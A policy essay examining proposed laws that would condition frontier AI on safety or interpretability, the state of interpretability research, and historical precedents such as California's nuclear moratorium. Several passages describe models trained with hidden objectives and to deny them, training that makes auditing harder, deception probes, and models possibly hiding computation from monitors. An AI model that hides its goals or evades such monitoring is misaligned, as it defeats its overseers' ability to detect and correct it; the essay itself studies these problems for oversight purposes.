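Both bills were still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the measures at the top of the party's agenda. But bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would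 have to reintroduce them. President Trump would probably also veto them if they passed. The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

An older bill, S. 2938, sets a condition that developers could meet at once. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025 to bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Developers would not have to prove that their models are safe. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. It gives the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, according to the copy of its text on congress.wiki, so any harder condition would come later. This bill too will lapse in January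 unless it passes.

### Amodei's power to block

Anthropic long preferred laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, but in June 2026 it called for compulsory testing by outside experts, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan. The plan would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

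Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Developers would assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would have much the same access to the company as an employee.

The fourth principle would limit how quickly AI can help build its successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models, although they could use it for safety work in the meantime. Unlike an understanding requirement, this restriction would end on a set date unless an agency extended it.

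Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to making progress conditional on safety. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him as wanting the government to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Such a rule could stop training as well as deployment. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

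Without values, nobody can say how long such a block would last. An agency that accepted good test results and strong security might clear most models within months, while one that wanted proof that a model had no dangerous mechanisms might clear none. Under Amodei's plan, however, an agency would have to act to stop a new model, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill the model would stay off the market if the department did nothing.

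The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries about the opposite failure, in which the rules stop nothing. He supports compulsory risk reports and outside tests but doesn't see how to word the reporting requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't game it. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. Only the second reason would still apply if every relevant country joined.

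Congress hasn't adopted the principles, but Anthropic has imposed a small condition on itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. Anthropic alone judges whether it is. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

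### OpenAI's limit based on monitoring

Pachocki's essay of 22 November comes closer to interpretability. He proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

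This is a condition on monitorability, which means how well overseers can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. A monitor can be useful without anyone knowing which circuits produced the text it reads. But written reasoning can misdescribe the computation, as Claude's account of its addition did, so a later monitor might read the model's internal activity instead. The milestone would then depend on mechanistic interpretability, which Pachocki's wording allows but doesn't require.

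He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position *i*. The log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where the last term is for token *N*. A lower *L* means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its private code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) was about 37% and 40%. A later model at 0.76, or about 47%, began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até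 IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that he isn't proposing this range as the ceiling.

Perplexity measures pretraining, so a ceiling on perplexity alone would miss the effects of later training and longer reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little on OpenAI's graph. Developers also use different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

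On 30 November OpenAI adopted a version of this idea as company policy. Its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

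That trend is also why the condition could stay unmet. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to get worse. He thinks AI will help with monitoring research but doubts it will help fast enough to keep up with pretraining, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman accept that possibility, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Still, reaching the limit wouldn't take existing products off the market, and developers could presumably keep releasing new models below it. No other developer had publicly agreed to Pachocki's plan when The Vanguard USA reported on it, and OpenAI has not published a numerical ceiling or named anyone to enforce one.

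| Proposal | What it would bar | What would lift the bar | Who would decide | Could the bar last for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A new law | Congress | Yes, by design |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training, changing or newly deploying models above 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with rules in place | The government | Yes, through political deadlock |
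| Sanders–Casar approval | Releasing covered models to the public | Approval under rules not yet written | The new department | Depends on the rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying models above 10²⁶ operations | Taking part in federal tests | Department of Energy | Unlikely |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Training or deploying models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities | Better safeguards | A qualified agency | Depends on the standard |
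| OpenAI's thresholds | Going beyond an agreed capability level | Better monitoring, for the first threshold | Not settled | Yes, if monitoring keeps getting harder |

### Should a law demand interpretability now?

In 2025, Amodei opposed an interpretability mandate because it wasn't clear what a law should require, though he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how very powerful systems work. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, so that companies could learn from one another. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that lead to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems.

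In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) also start from the lack of understanding of AI models, and they criticise the tests that regulators would use in place of that understanding. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers know what causes the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. The paper concludes that no test before release can guarantee safety without a major breakthrough in interpretability.

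To show how fragile the scores are, they took 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark, wrote each one in 20 slightly different ways and gave them to 11 models. An automated judge scored the 35,200 answers. Changes as small as a switch from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into dangerous advice. Depending on the wording, the safety score varied by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for one. Some of this variation could be chance, but for the median model, scores differed significantly between about a quarter of the pairs of wordings, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance alone.

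The models were fairly small, so the figures may not apply to frontier systems. The experiment is also better evidence against relying on one wording than against behavioural testing in general, since a regulator could use 20 wordings too. More wordings would give a better average but would still miss inputs nobody thought to test. That limitation is the stronger part of the argument and doesn't depend on the experiment.

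If both arguments are right, a law that required a guarantee of safety would stop releases, because the tests that might provide one don't exist yet. Neither Amodei nor Stanovsky and colleagues recommend that. Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate AI according to its use. They would require doctors, judges and other people to oversee AI in high-risk work, with audits of its real decisions, and would require warnings on lower-risk products. This is a reasonable way to handle a mistaken diagnosis, which a doctor may catch, but it does much less about a model that helps someone build a weapon or causes harm inside the company before its release.

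Amodei's fifth principle only partly avoids the objection he raised in 2025. Congress would no longer need to know what an interpretability test should look like, because an agency would decide which safeguards were enough. But the agency would then have to work out what such a test should look like, which Amodei thought lawmakers couldn't do.

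## How far interpretability is from meeting such a condition

Researchers can explain parts of what a frontier model does, and some of their tools help find flaws planted in a model. They can't describe a whole frontier model or show that one contains no dangerous mechanism. Reliable detection is therefore by far the closest of the three standards to being met, though most of the evidence for it comes from artificial tests.

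### How much of a model researchers can explain

Complete reverse engineering is a long way off, and the usual measure, the number of features found, may understate how far. Anthropic has found 30 million out of perhaps a billion, but Amodei notes that the company's most capable models are more complicated still. The 30 million may also exaggerate what researchers understand, because sparse autoencoders find some features that look meaningful even in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Those features presumably reflect patterns in the input text rather than anything the network does with it.

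Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a layer's activity through a different computation from the model's own, and that a feature with a sensible label may have no effect on what the model does next. So even a list of a billion labelled features wouldn't be the pseudocode this standard requires.

Circuits come closer to pseudocode, but researchers have traced few of them. Anthropic's team said in 2025 that its diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. If a short prompt takes three hours to explain, one full-time researcher could explain perhaps 600 a year, about as many as a service handling 100 million prompts a day receives in half a second.

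Computing power looks like a smaller problem than labour. Barez and colleagues report that training the replacement parts needed for circuit tracing can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and they call the method intractable for frontier models. On financial grounds, that seems too pessimistic. If processor time rose in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need several hundred thousand hours, or roughly $1 million at a few dollars an hour. Frontier developers spend far more than that on a single training run. However, processor time could rise faster than model size, because a larger model has more features to find.

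The design of newer models adds a difficulty that more money may not fix. Many contain dozens or hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and send each word through only a few. When a researcher changes the activity at one point to test its effect, the model may use different experts further along, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself did.

As Orgad and colleagues point out, most studies also examine how a model picks a single next word, whereas a model in use writes many in a row. AI agents are harder still to explain. They carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so an explanation has to cover the whole sequence of choices. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a full mechanistic understanding of such behaviour as "far beyond current capabilities" in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. They are more hopeful about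 narrower work, such as finding the circuits that make a model follow harmful instructions.

Researchers don't always explain even tiny networks correctly. Barez and colleagues cite a series of papers on small networks that had learned group operations, which generalize adding hours on a clock. One team explained the networks' method in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. An examiner who had approved the 2023 explanation would have made an understandable mistake, and these networks are vastly simpler than any commercial model.

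### Are neurons easier to read than people thought?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the outlook is much better than this. He thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce.

His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

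He found similar cases in language models. One neuron fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on strings of seemingly random characters from web addresses. He decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words. He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones during training. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

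His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activity can go up or down, and he counts the two directions, or poles, separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference, but a looser definition of success might explain some of it. thezvi warns against treating the headline numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't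 directly comparable.

If Cammarata is right, that would help most with a rule that required developers to list all of a model's mechanisms and check each one. Nobody knows how many features a model has, so nobody can show that a list of features is complete. But developers know exactly how many neurons their model has, so they would start with a complete list of parts and would still have to work out what each part does.

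Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this remaining job is the hard one. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting groups of three or more. Researchers could ignore pairs that never fire together, but they'd be looking for rare dangerous combinations. Nanda also thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

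Researchers could also understand most neurons and still fail to explain most of the reasoning that runs through them. If a piece of reasoning passes through 20 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12%. Cammarata would answer that the neurons aren't independent. He thinks understanding compounds, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron that researchers identify narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. That seems plausible, and researchers could test it by predicting an unexplained neuron's job from its neighbours before looking at what makes it fire.

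For now, Cammarata's essay is better evidence that individual neurons are readable than that whole networks are. He calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what the field needs. The technical paper on the language-model results had not been released when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. His employer, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, also benefits from optimism about interpretability.

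Other researchers are trying to put a model's internal states into ordinary language, often by having a language model describe them. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* reports an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time, and watched its layers as it counted. The written answer contained only the five numbers, so anything else the model was computing could show up only in its layers. A description in words would be much easier for an examiner to use than a list of neurons, but somebody would have to check it against the computation, because a model can misdescribe its own workings.

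### What auditing games have found

Researchers can already measure progress towards the detection standard with auditing games. In these games, one group trains a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and to deny having it. Auditors then try to find the quirk. Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by giving it to only some of the auditors.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known game, the one Amodei described. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the result in favour of interpretability. The result is weak evidence for interpretability because the successful teams had more data as well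 as better tools, and they may have succeeded mainly by searching the training data.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a particular country. None of the models disclosed its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers then built an AI agent to audit the models and gave it different sets of tools. The tools that helped most had other AI models write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which is a form of behavioural testing and explains nothing about the model's internal computation.

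This result complicates an understanding requirement. If the law requires only a high detection rate, a developer might pass without understanding its model at all, but requiring interpretability tools might lower the detection rate. A regulator that mainly wants to catch dangerous models should probably let developers use any method that works, but the law would then no longer require understanding.

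Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training to avoid being caught made auditing harder still. An examiner could therefore make the test easier or harder while testing for the same behaviour. Using planted behaviours also makes a pass harder to interpret. *Would this change your answer? (2026)*, which uses a similar method to compare interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviours would help as much with ones that arise naturally.

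### Simple probes and false alarms

The best detection figures come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to distinguish honest from deceptive answers using a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes can also detect information that isn't visible in the output. In some reasoning models, the internal signal for refusing a request falls sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model writes its answer.

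If deception is rare, even a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 97% of those. In a million answers, it would raise 97 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. This matters less for a test before release, in which staff could examine each alarm or look for a pattern across many, but it matters a lot if the safety case depends on withdrawing a model after a handful of alarms, as in Grosse's sketch.

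Probes can also fail without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that monitoring tools often get worse when the inputs differ from those researchers used to build them, and a monitor that stops working doesn't produce an error message. Probes also provide very little understanding. A probe can indicate that a model's internal state resembles earlier examples of deception, but not why the model is deceiving anyone or which circuits are responsible.

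Still, probes make the detection standard look achievable. The biggest gap is in the evidence about flaws that nobody planted. To fill it, examiners would need a collection of real flaws that developers had discovered by other means, so they could check how many a new tool would have found.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

A good detector wouldn't be enough to satisfy a rule that required justified confidence that a model isn't dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and concluded that governments increasingly expect evidence current methods can't provide, including evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't establish this, because a model could hide an objective during the tests. Seth and Sankarapu consider evidence from inside the model necessary, but don't think interpretability is mature enough to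 provide the missing evidence on its own.

To illustrate part of the problem, Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who announce that they have found no deception circuit but have examined only 30% of the model's computation. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

A little probability shows how much coverage an examiner would need. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and let *c* be the share of the computation that researchers have examined. Suppose that the mechanism sits in one place, is equally likely to be anywhere, and that researchers would recognise it on sight. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

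*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*)

If *q* is 10%, examining 30% of the model reduces the chance only to about 7%, and examining 90% reduces it to about 1%. To get below one in 1,000, researchers would have to examine more than 99% of the model. These assumptions are optimistic, because researchers might examine a dangerous mechanism and mislabel it as harmless. They might also find and remove a deception circuit but miss a backup that takes over.

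*What Lies Beyond Perception (2026)* sets out a more general limit. Let *φ*(*s*) be the model's internal representation of a situation *s*, and let *p* be the tool that reads it. If the tool gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently:

if *p*(*φ*(*s*₁)) ≠ *p*(*φ*(*s*₂)), then *φ*(*s*₁) ≠ *φ*(*s*₂)

If a tool gives the same reading for two situations, the model may represent them in the same way, or the tool may have merged two different representations. For example, a tool that showed only the topic of a model's internal state would give the same reading for an honest statement and a lie about money. An examiner who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two.

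A tool that loses information about a network can't prove that the network doesn't make a particular distinction, because the distinction may be in what was lost. Barez and colleagues think that translating a network into terms people can follow always loses some information. If both points hold, researchers can't turn a readable explanation into a general proof of safety. A tool that discarded only harmless details could still be enough, provided it never represented a dangerous state and a safe one as the same. But researchers would have to prove that the tool had this property, which may be just as hard.

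Another weakness is that researchers study interpretable copies of a network in place of the network itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* finds these copies fragile and warns that an adversary could exploit this to make an interpretation misleading. The same analysis can help researchers certify when to trust an interpretation, which is the kind of assurance a regulator would want. The adversary might also be a future model. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models will learn to spread a computation across many components or hide information in tangled ones, so that better tools lead to models that are harder to inspect.

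Some researchers think these problems could be avoided by no longer using the original model. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything dangerous in it. But the numbers inside the "understood" part may carry information that nobody has noticed, and many pieces that make sense separately could still do something unexpected together. Judging by the replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, the partial copy might also perform much worse than the original.

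Justified confidence in the ordinary sense may still be possible, because it doesn't require proof. Courts and regulators act on strong evidence, and an examiner could combine interpretability with behavioural tests and monitoring. But nobody has established how much of a model researchers would need to examine, or even how to measure how much they have examined.

### The forecasts

In 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or between about 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He calls this an "MRI for AI". His main reason was the speed of recent progress, since a year earlier researchers couldn't trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts. Because he was forecasting a diagnostic tool, his prediction supports optimism about detecting problems much more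 than about complete reverse engineering. He also feared that the most powerful AI would arrive before then, perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic has about a year left at most to meet its nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. It will be hard to tell whether it has succeeded, because the goal doesn't define "most" or "reliably". The published evidence doesn't suggest success is close. The most useful tools in AuditBench tested behaviour. Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that current interpretability methods are hard to scale to frontier models and that their value for safety remains in dispute.

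Nanda is more pessimistic about high reliability, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He once believed that interpretability could realistically achieve it. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he argued that interpretability may never be truly reliable if humans have to do the research. Tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. He also expects models to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules, and he doesn't know whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception.

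He still thinks the research is useful, because even an unreliable tool is worth having if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards. He is also unsure of his pessimism, because he doesn't feel able to predict what would happen if large numbers of very capable AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. He thinks research on that scale could plausibly happen before superintelligence.

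Amodei and Nanda could both be right. Amodei predicts a tool that finds many problems, while Nanda doubts that any tool will find nearly all of them in a system much smarter than its examiners. If so, developers could begin to meet a rule that required a useful scan in the 2030s, but they still could not meet one that required near-certainty.

Research priorities have moved in Nanda's direction. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse engineering towards pragmatic work, in which researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. One reason was evidence that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on such tasks. Anthropic is the main exception. Fewer people are now working on the complete reverse engineering that a strict rule would demand. A mandate might reverse the trend, but without one the chance of success in any given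 year is probably falling.

AI researchers in the wider field were also doubtful, even about a goal easier than any of the three standards. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked them whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, and only 20% thought it more likely than not. They answered before the first results from circuit tracing or the auditing games, so their view carries limited weight now.

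Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response to Cammarata, compares AI to the steam engine, which people used long before they understood it. That history is a reason to hope the science will arrive, though perhaps not soon. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Hyperdimensional also quotes Olah's warning that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", in which case more time wouldn't help.

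### How long each standard might take

A detection standard based on planted flaws could be achievable within a few years. Researchers already run the tests, and their main remaining task is to agree on how to plant the flaws, how many to plant and how many false alarms to allow. A standard for naturally occurring flaws would take longer. Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 seems reasonable for it, though perhaps a little early.

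Justified confidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is probably decades away, unless the regulator accepts something much weaker than a full list of the model's mechanisms. Cammarata's findings are the best reason to expect it sooner. The wait could shrink to years if those findings also hold for frontier models and researchers learn to explain how neurons act in combination. The condition may never be met if the regulator requires proof.

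Complete reverse engineering may also never happen, at least for whichever model is newest. Automation is the most plausible way to catch up, but AI systems might write an explanation too long for any person to read. A regulator would then have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and nobody would fully understand those either.

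## Earlier bans that waited on a scientific or technical condition

Most of the well-known halts that depended on a scientific or technical condition ended within a few years, so conditional bans don't always become permanent. But California's 1976 ban on new nuclear power plants has lasted half a century. It is the closest precedent for a strict understanding requirement, because it also requires something that nobody had when it passed.

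### California's fifty-year wait

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. Under California's 1976 law, the California Energy Commission, which licenses large power plants, may not approve a new fission plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The federal government must also have approved that technology.

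The condition can be met before anyone has built a disposal site, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*. Once the commission reports a favourable finding, either house of the legislature has 100 legislative days to send it back. If the commission reaches the same conclusion again, the two houses can overrule it only by passing a statute. The law sets no overall deadline and has no expiry date. It exempted four reactors that were already under construction, all of which opened in the 1980s.

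A separate provision required the commission to report in January 1978 on whether it could make the finding yet, and it reported that it could not. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused in an order that Ryan forwarded to the federal nuclear regulator (*California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, 1978). The commission called its answer advisory, promised to keep monitoring progress, and expected significant developments soon. One milestone it listed was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground site in New Mexico, which it expected by about the mid-1980s. The site opened in 1999 and takes waste from nuclear weapons work, not spent fuel from power stations.

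Utilities also challenged the law in court and lost. Congress had left radiation safety to the federal government, so California could not have banned reactors for being unsafe. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state's purpose was economic, because nobody could tell what a plant would eventually cost without a disposal method. The federal regulator was still licensing reactors despite the waste problem, but the justices saw no conflict, because a federal licence allows a utility to build a plant without requiring it to.

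The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the project ran into lawsuits, poor management and rising costs, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications in *AB 2647* (2026). The Obama administration abandoned the site in 2010. Five years later, the federal regulator's staff concluded that the design would meet the safety rules for the period after the repository closed, but Congress had already stopped funding the project. California's condition has probably gone unmet for political reasons at least as much as scientific ones.

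The ban applied regardless of how good the reactor was. In 1988 the president of the state's utilities commission conceded that new gas-cooled designs might be easier to license but ruled out any new plant until the country had solved the waste problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner*. Requiring mechanistic understanding would likewise stop an AI developer from deploying an unusually safe model that nobody could explain.

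Lawmakers have tried repeatedly to change the law. A 2008 bill that died in committee would have limited the ban to earthquake zones and directed state agencies to consider steel storage casks as a permanent answer to the waste problem (Washington Examiner, *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*). Another attempt failed in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB305*). The same month, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon filed a bill to exempt advanced reactors. *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (Nuclear News, 2026) says this would have effectively ended the moratorium.

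Days before its first committee hearing, Calderon's bill lost the exemption and was reduced to a study. *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (Davis Vanguard, 2026) describes campaigners' relief at the change. One of them, Haakon Williams, argued for keeping the ban because the country was "hardly any closer" to disposing of its nuclear waste than in 1976.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the study bill on 30 September 2026. The Energy Commission has until January 2028 to assess whether new reactors could help the state cheaply, and must recommend any changes to the ban, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The ban remains in force until the legislature acts on that advice. Newsom also signed a bill that day to plan for fusion power, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026).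 The 1976 law covers only fission, so fusion companies can go ahead without waiting for a waste site.

### What the California law cost

It is hard to estimate how much California lost because of the law, but it clearly led to the loss of one early project, a two-reactor plant called Sundesert that San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build in the desert. The 1978 review was meant to help the legislature decide whether to exempt Sundesert. The legislature didn't, and the company gave up later that year. The plant would have been nearly as large as Diablo Canyon, the state's one remaining nuclear plant, which generated over 8% of the electricity produced in California last year.

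After that, the law may have prevented very little for a long time. No reactor that an American utility ordered between 1975 and 2007 was built in any state. Opponents of Calderon's bill point to the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where costs reached $32 billion. California also had alternatives. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants provided 70% of the state's electricity generation last year, up from about 49% in 2020. California households pay nearly twice the national average for power, but critics of nuclear energy expect new reactors to raise bills further.

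The ban also made its own drawbacks harder to see. Calderon complained that in 2021 state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their models of a clean electricity system because the law prohibited them, although the agencies agreed that nuclear power counted as clean. Legislators therefore had no official comparison of the system with and without reactors. An AI rule could easily have the same effect, because nobody would collect figures on what people would have done with a model that developers weren't allowed to release.

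In 1983, Wisconsin passed a condition similar to California's, and repealed it in 2016. Kentucky adopted one in 1984 and replaced it in 2017 with a requirement for a storage plan. Legislators gave up on both conditions after 33 years, when neither had been met. Repeal seemed the most likely ending for an understanding requirement too, but these laws lasted much longer than the illustrative 5% yearly chance of repeal would suggest. At that rate, a law would have only about an 18% chance of surviving 33 years and an 8% chance of surviving 50.

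### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in late 1998, without passing a law to do so. Approval required votes by the member governments, and enough of them refused to support new applications. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

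Officials could meet that condition by writing legislation, though it took them years. The new rules applied from April 2004. A month later the European Commission, the Union's executive, approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food. The decision had passed to the Commission because the national ministers deadlocked. The halt had lasted about five and a half years.

American officials claimed that the halt cost their maize growers around $300 million a year in lost exports. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been a general de facto moratorium and that it had caused "undue delay" in approvals, contrary to an agreement on food safety and plant and animal health. The panel didn't accept uncertain science or the wait for better laws as an excuse. It didn't decide whether GM food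 was safe, or dispute that Europe could require approval before sale. Approvals had resumed two years before the ruling, so the ruling can't have ended the halt, although the complaint may have led the Commission to act sooner.

For farmers, the halt never fully ended. The Union has approved many GM crops for import, but the only one grown commercially there is a maize it authorised in 1998. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban cultivation without disputing a crop's safety, and more than half did so within months. An AI regulator could likewise resume approving models while national governments blocked most of them.

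The WTO case would be a weak precedent for an AI company challenging an understanding requirement. The agreement behind it concerns food, animals and plants, not software, and the WTO has lacked a working appeals body since 2019.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists called for the shortest of these halts. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the altered organisms from spreading. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter.

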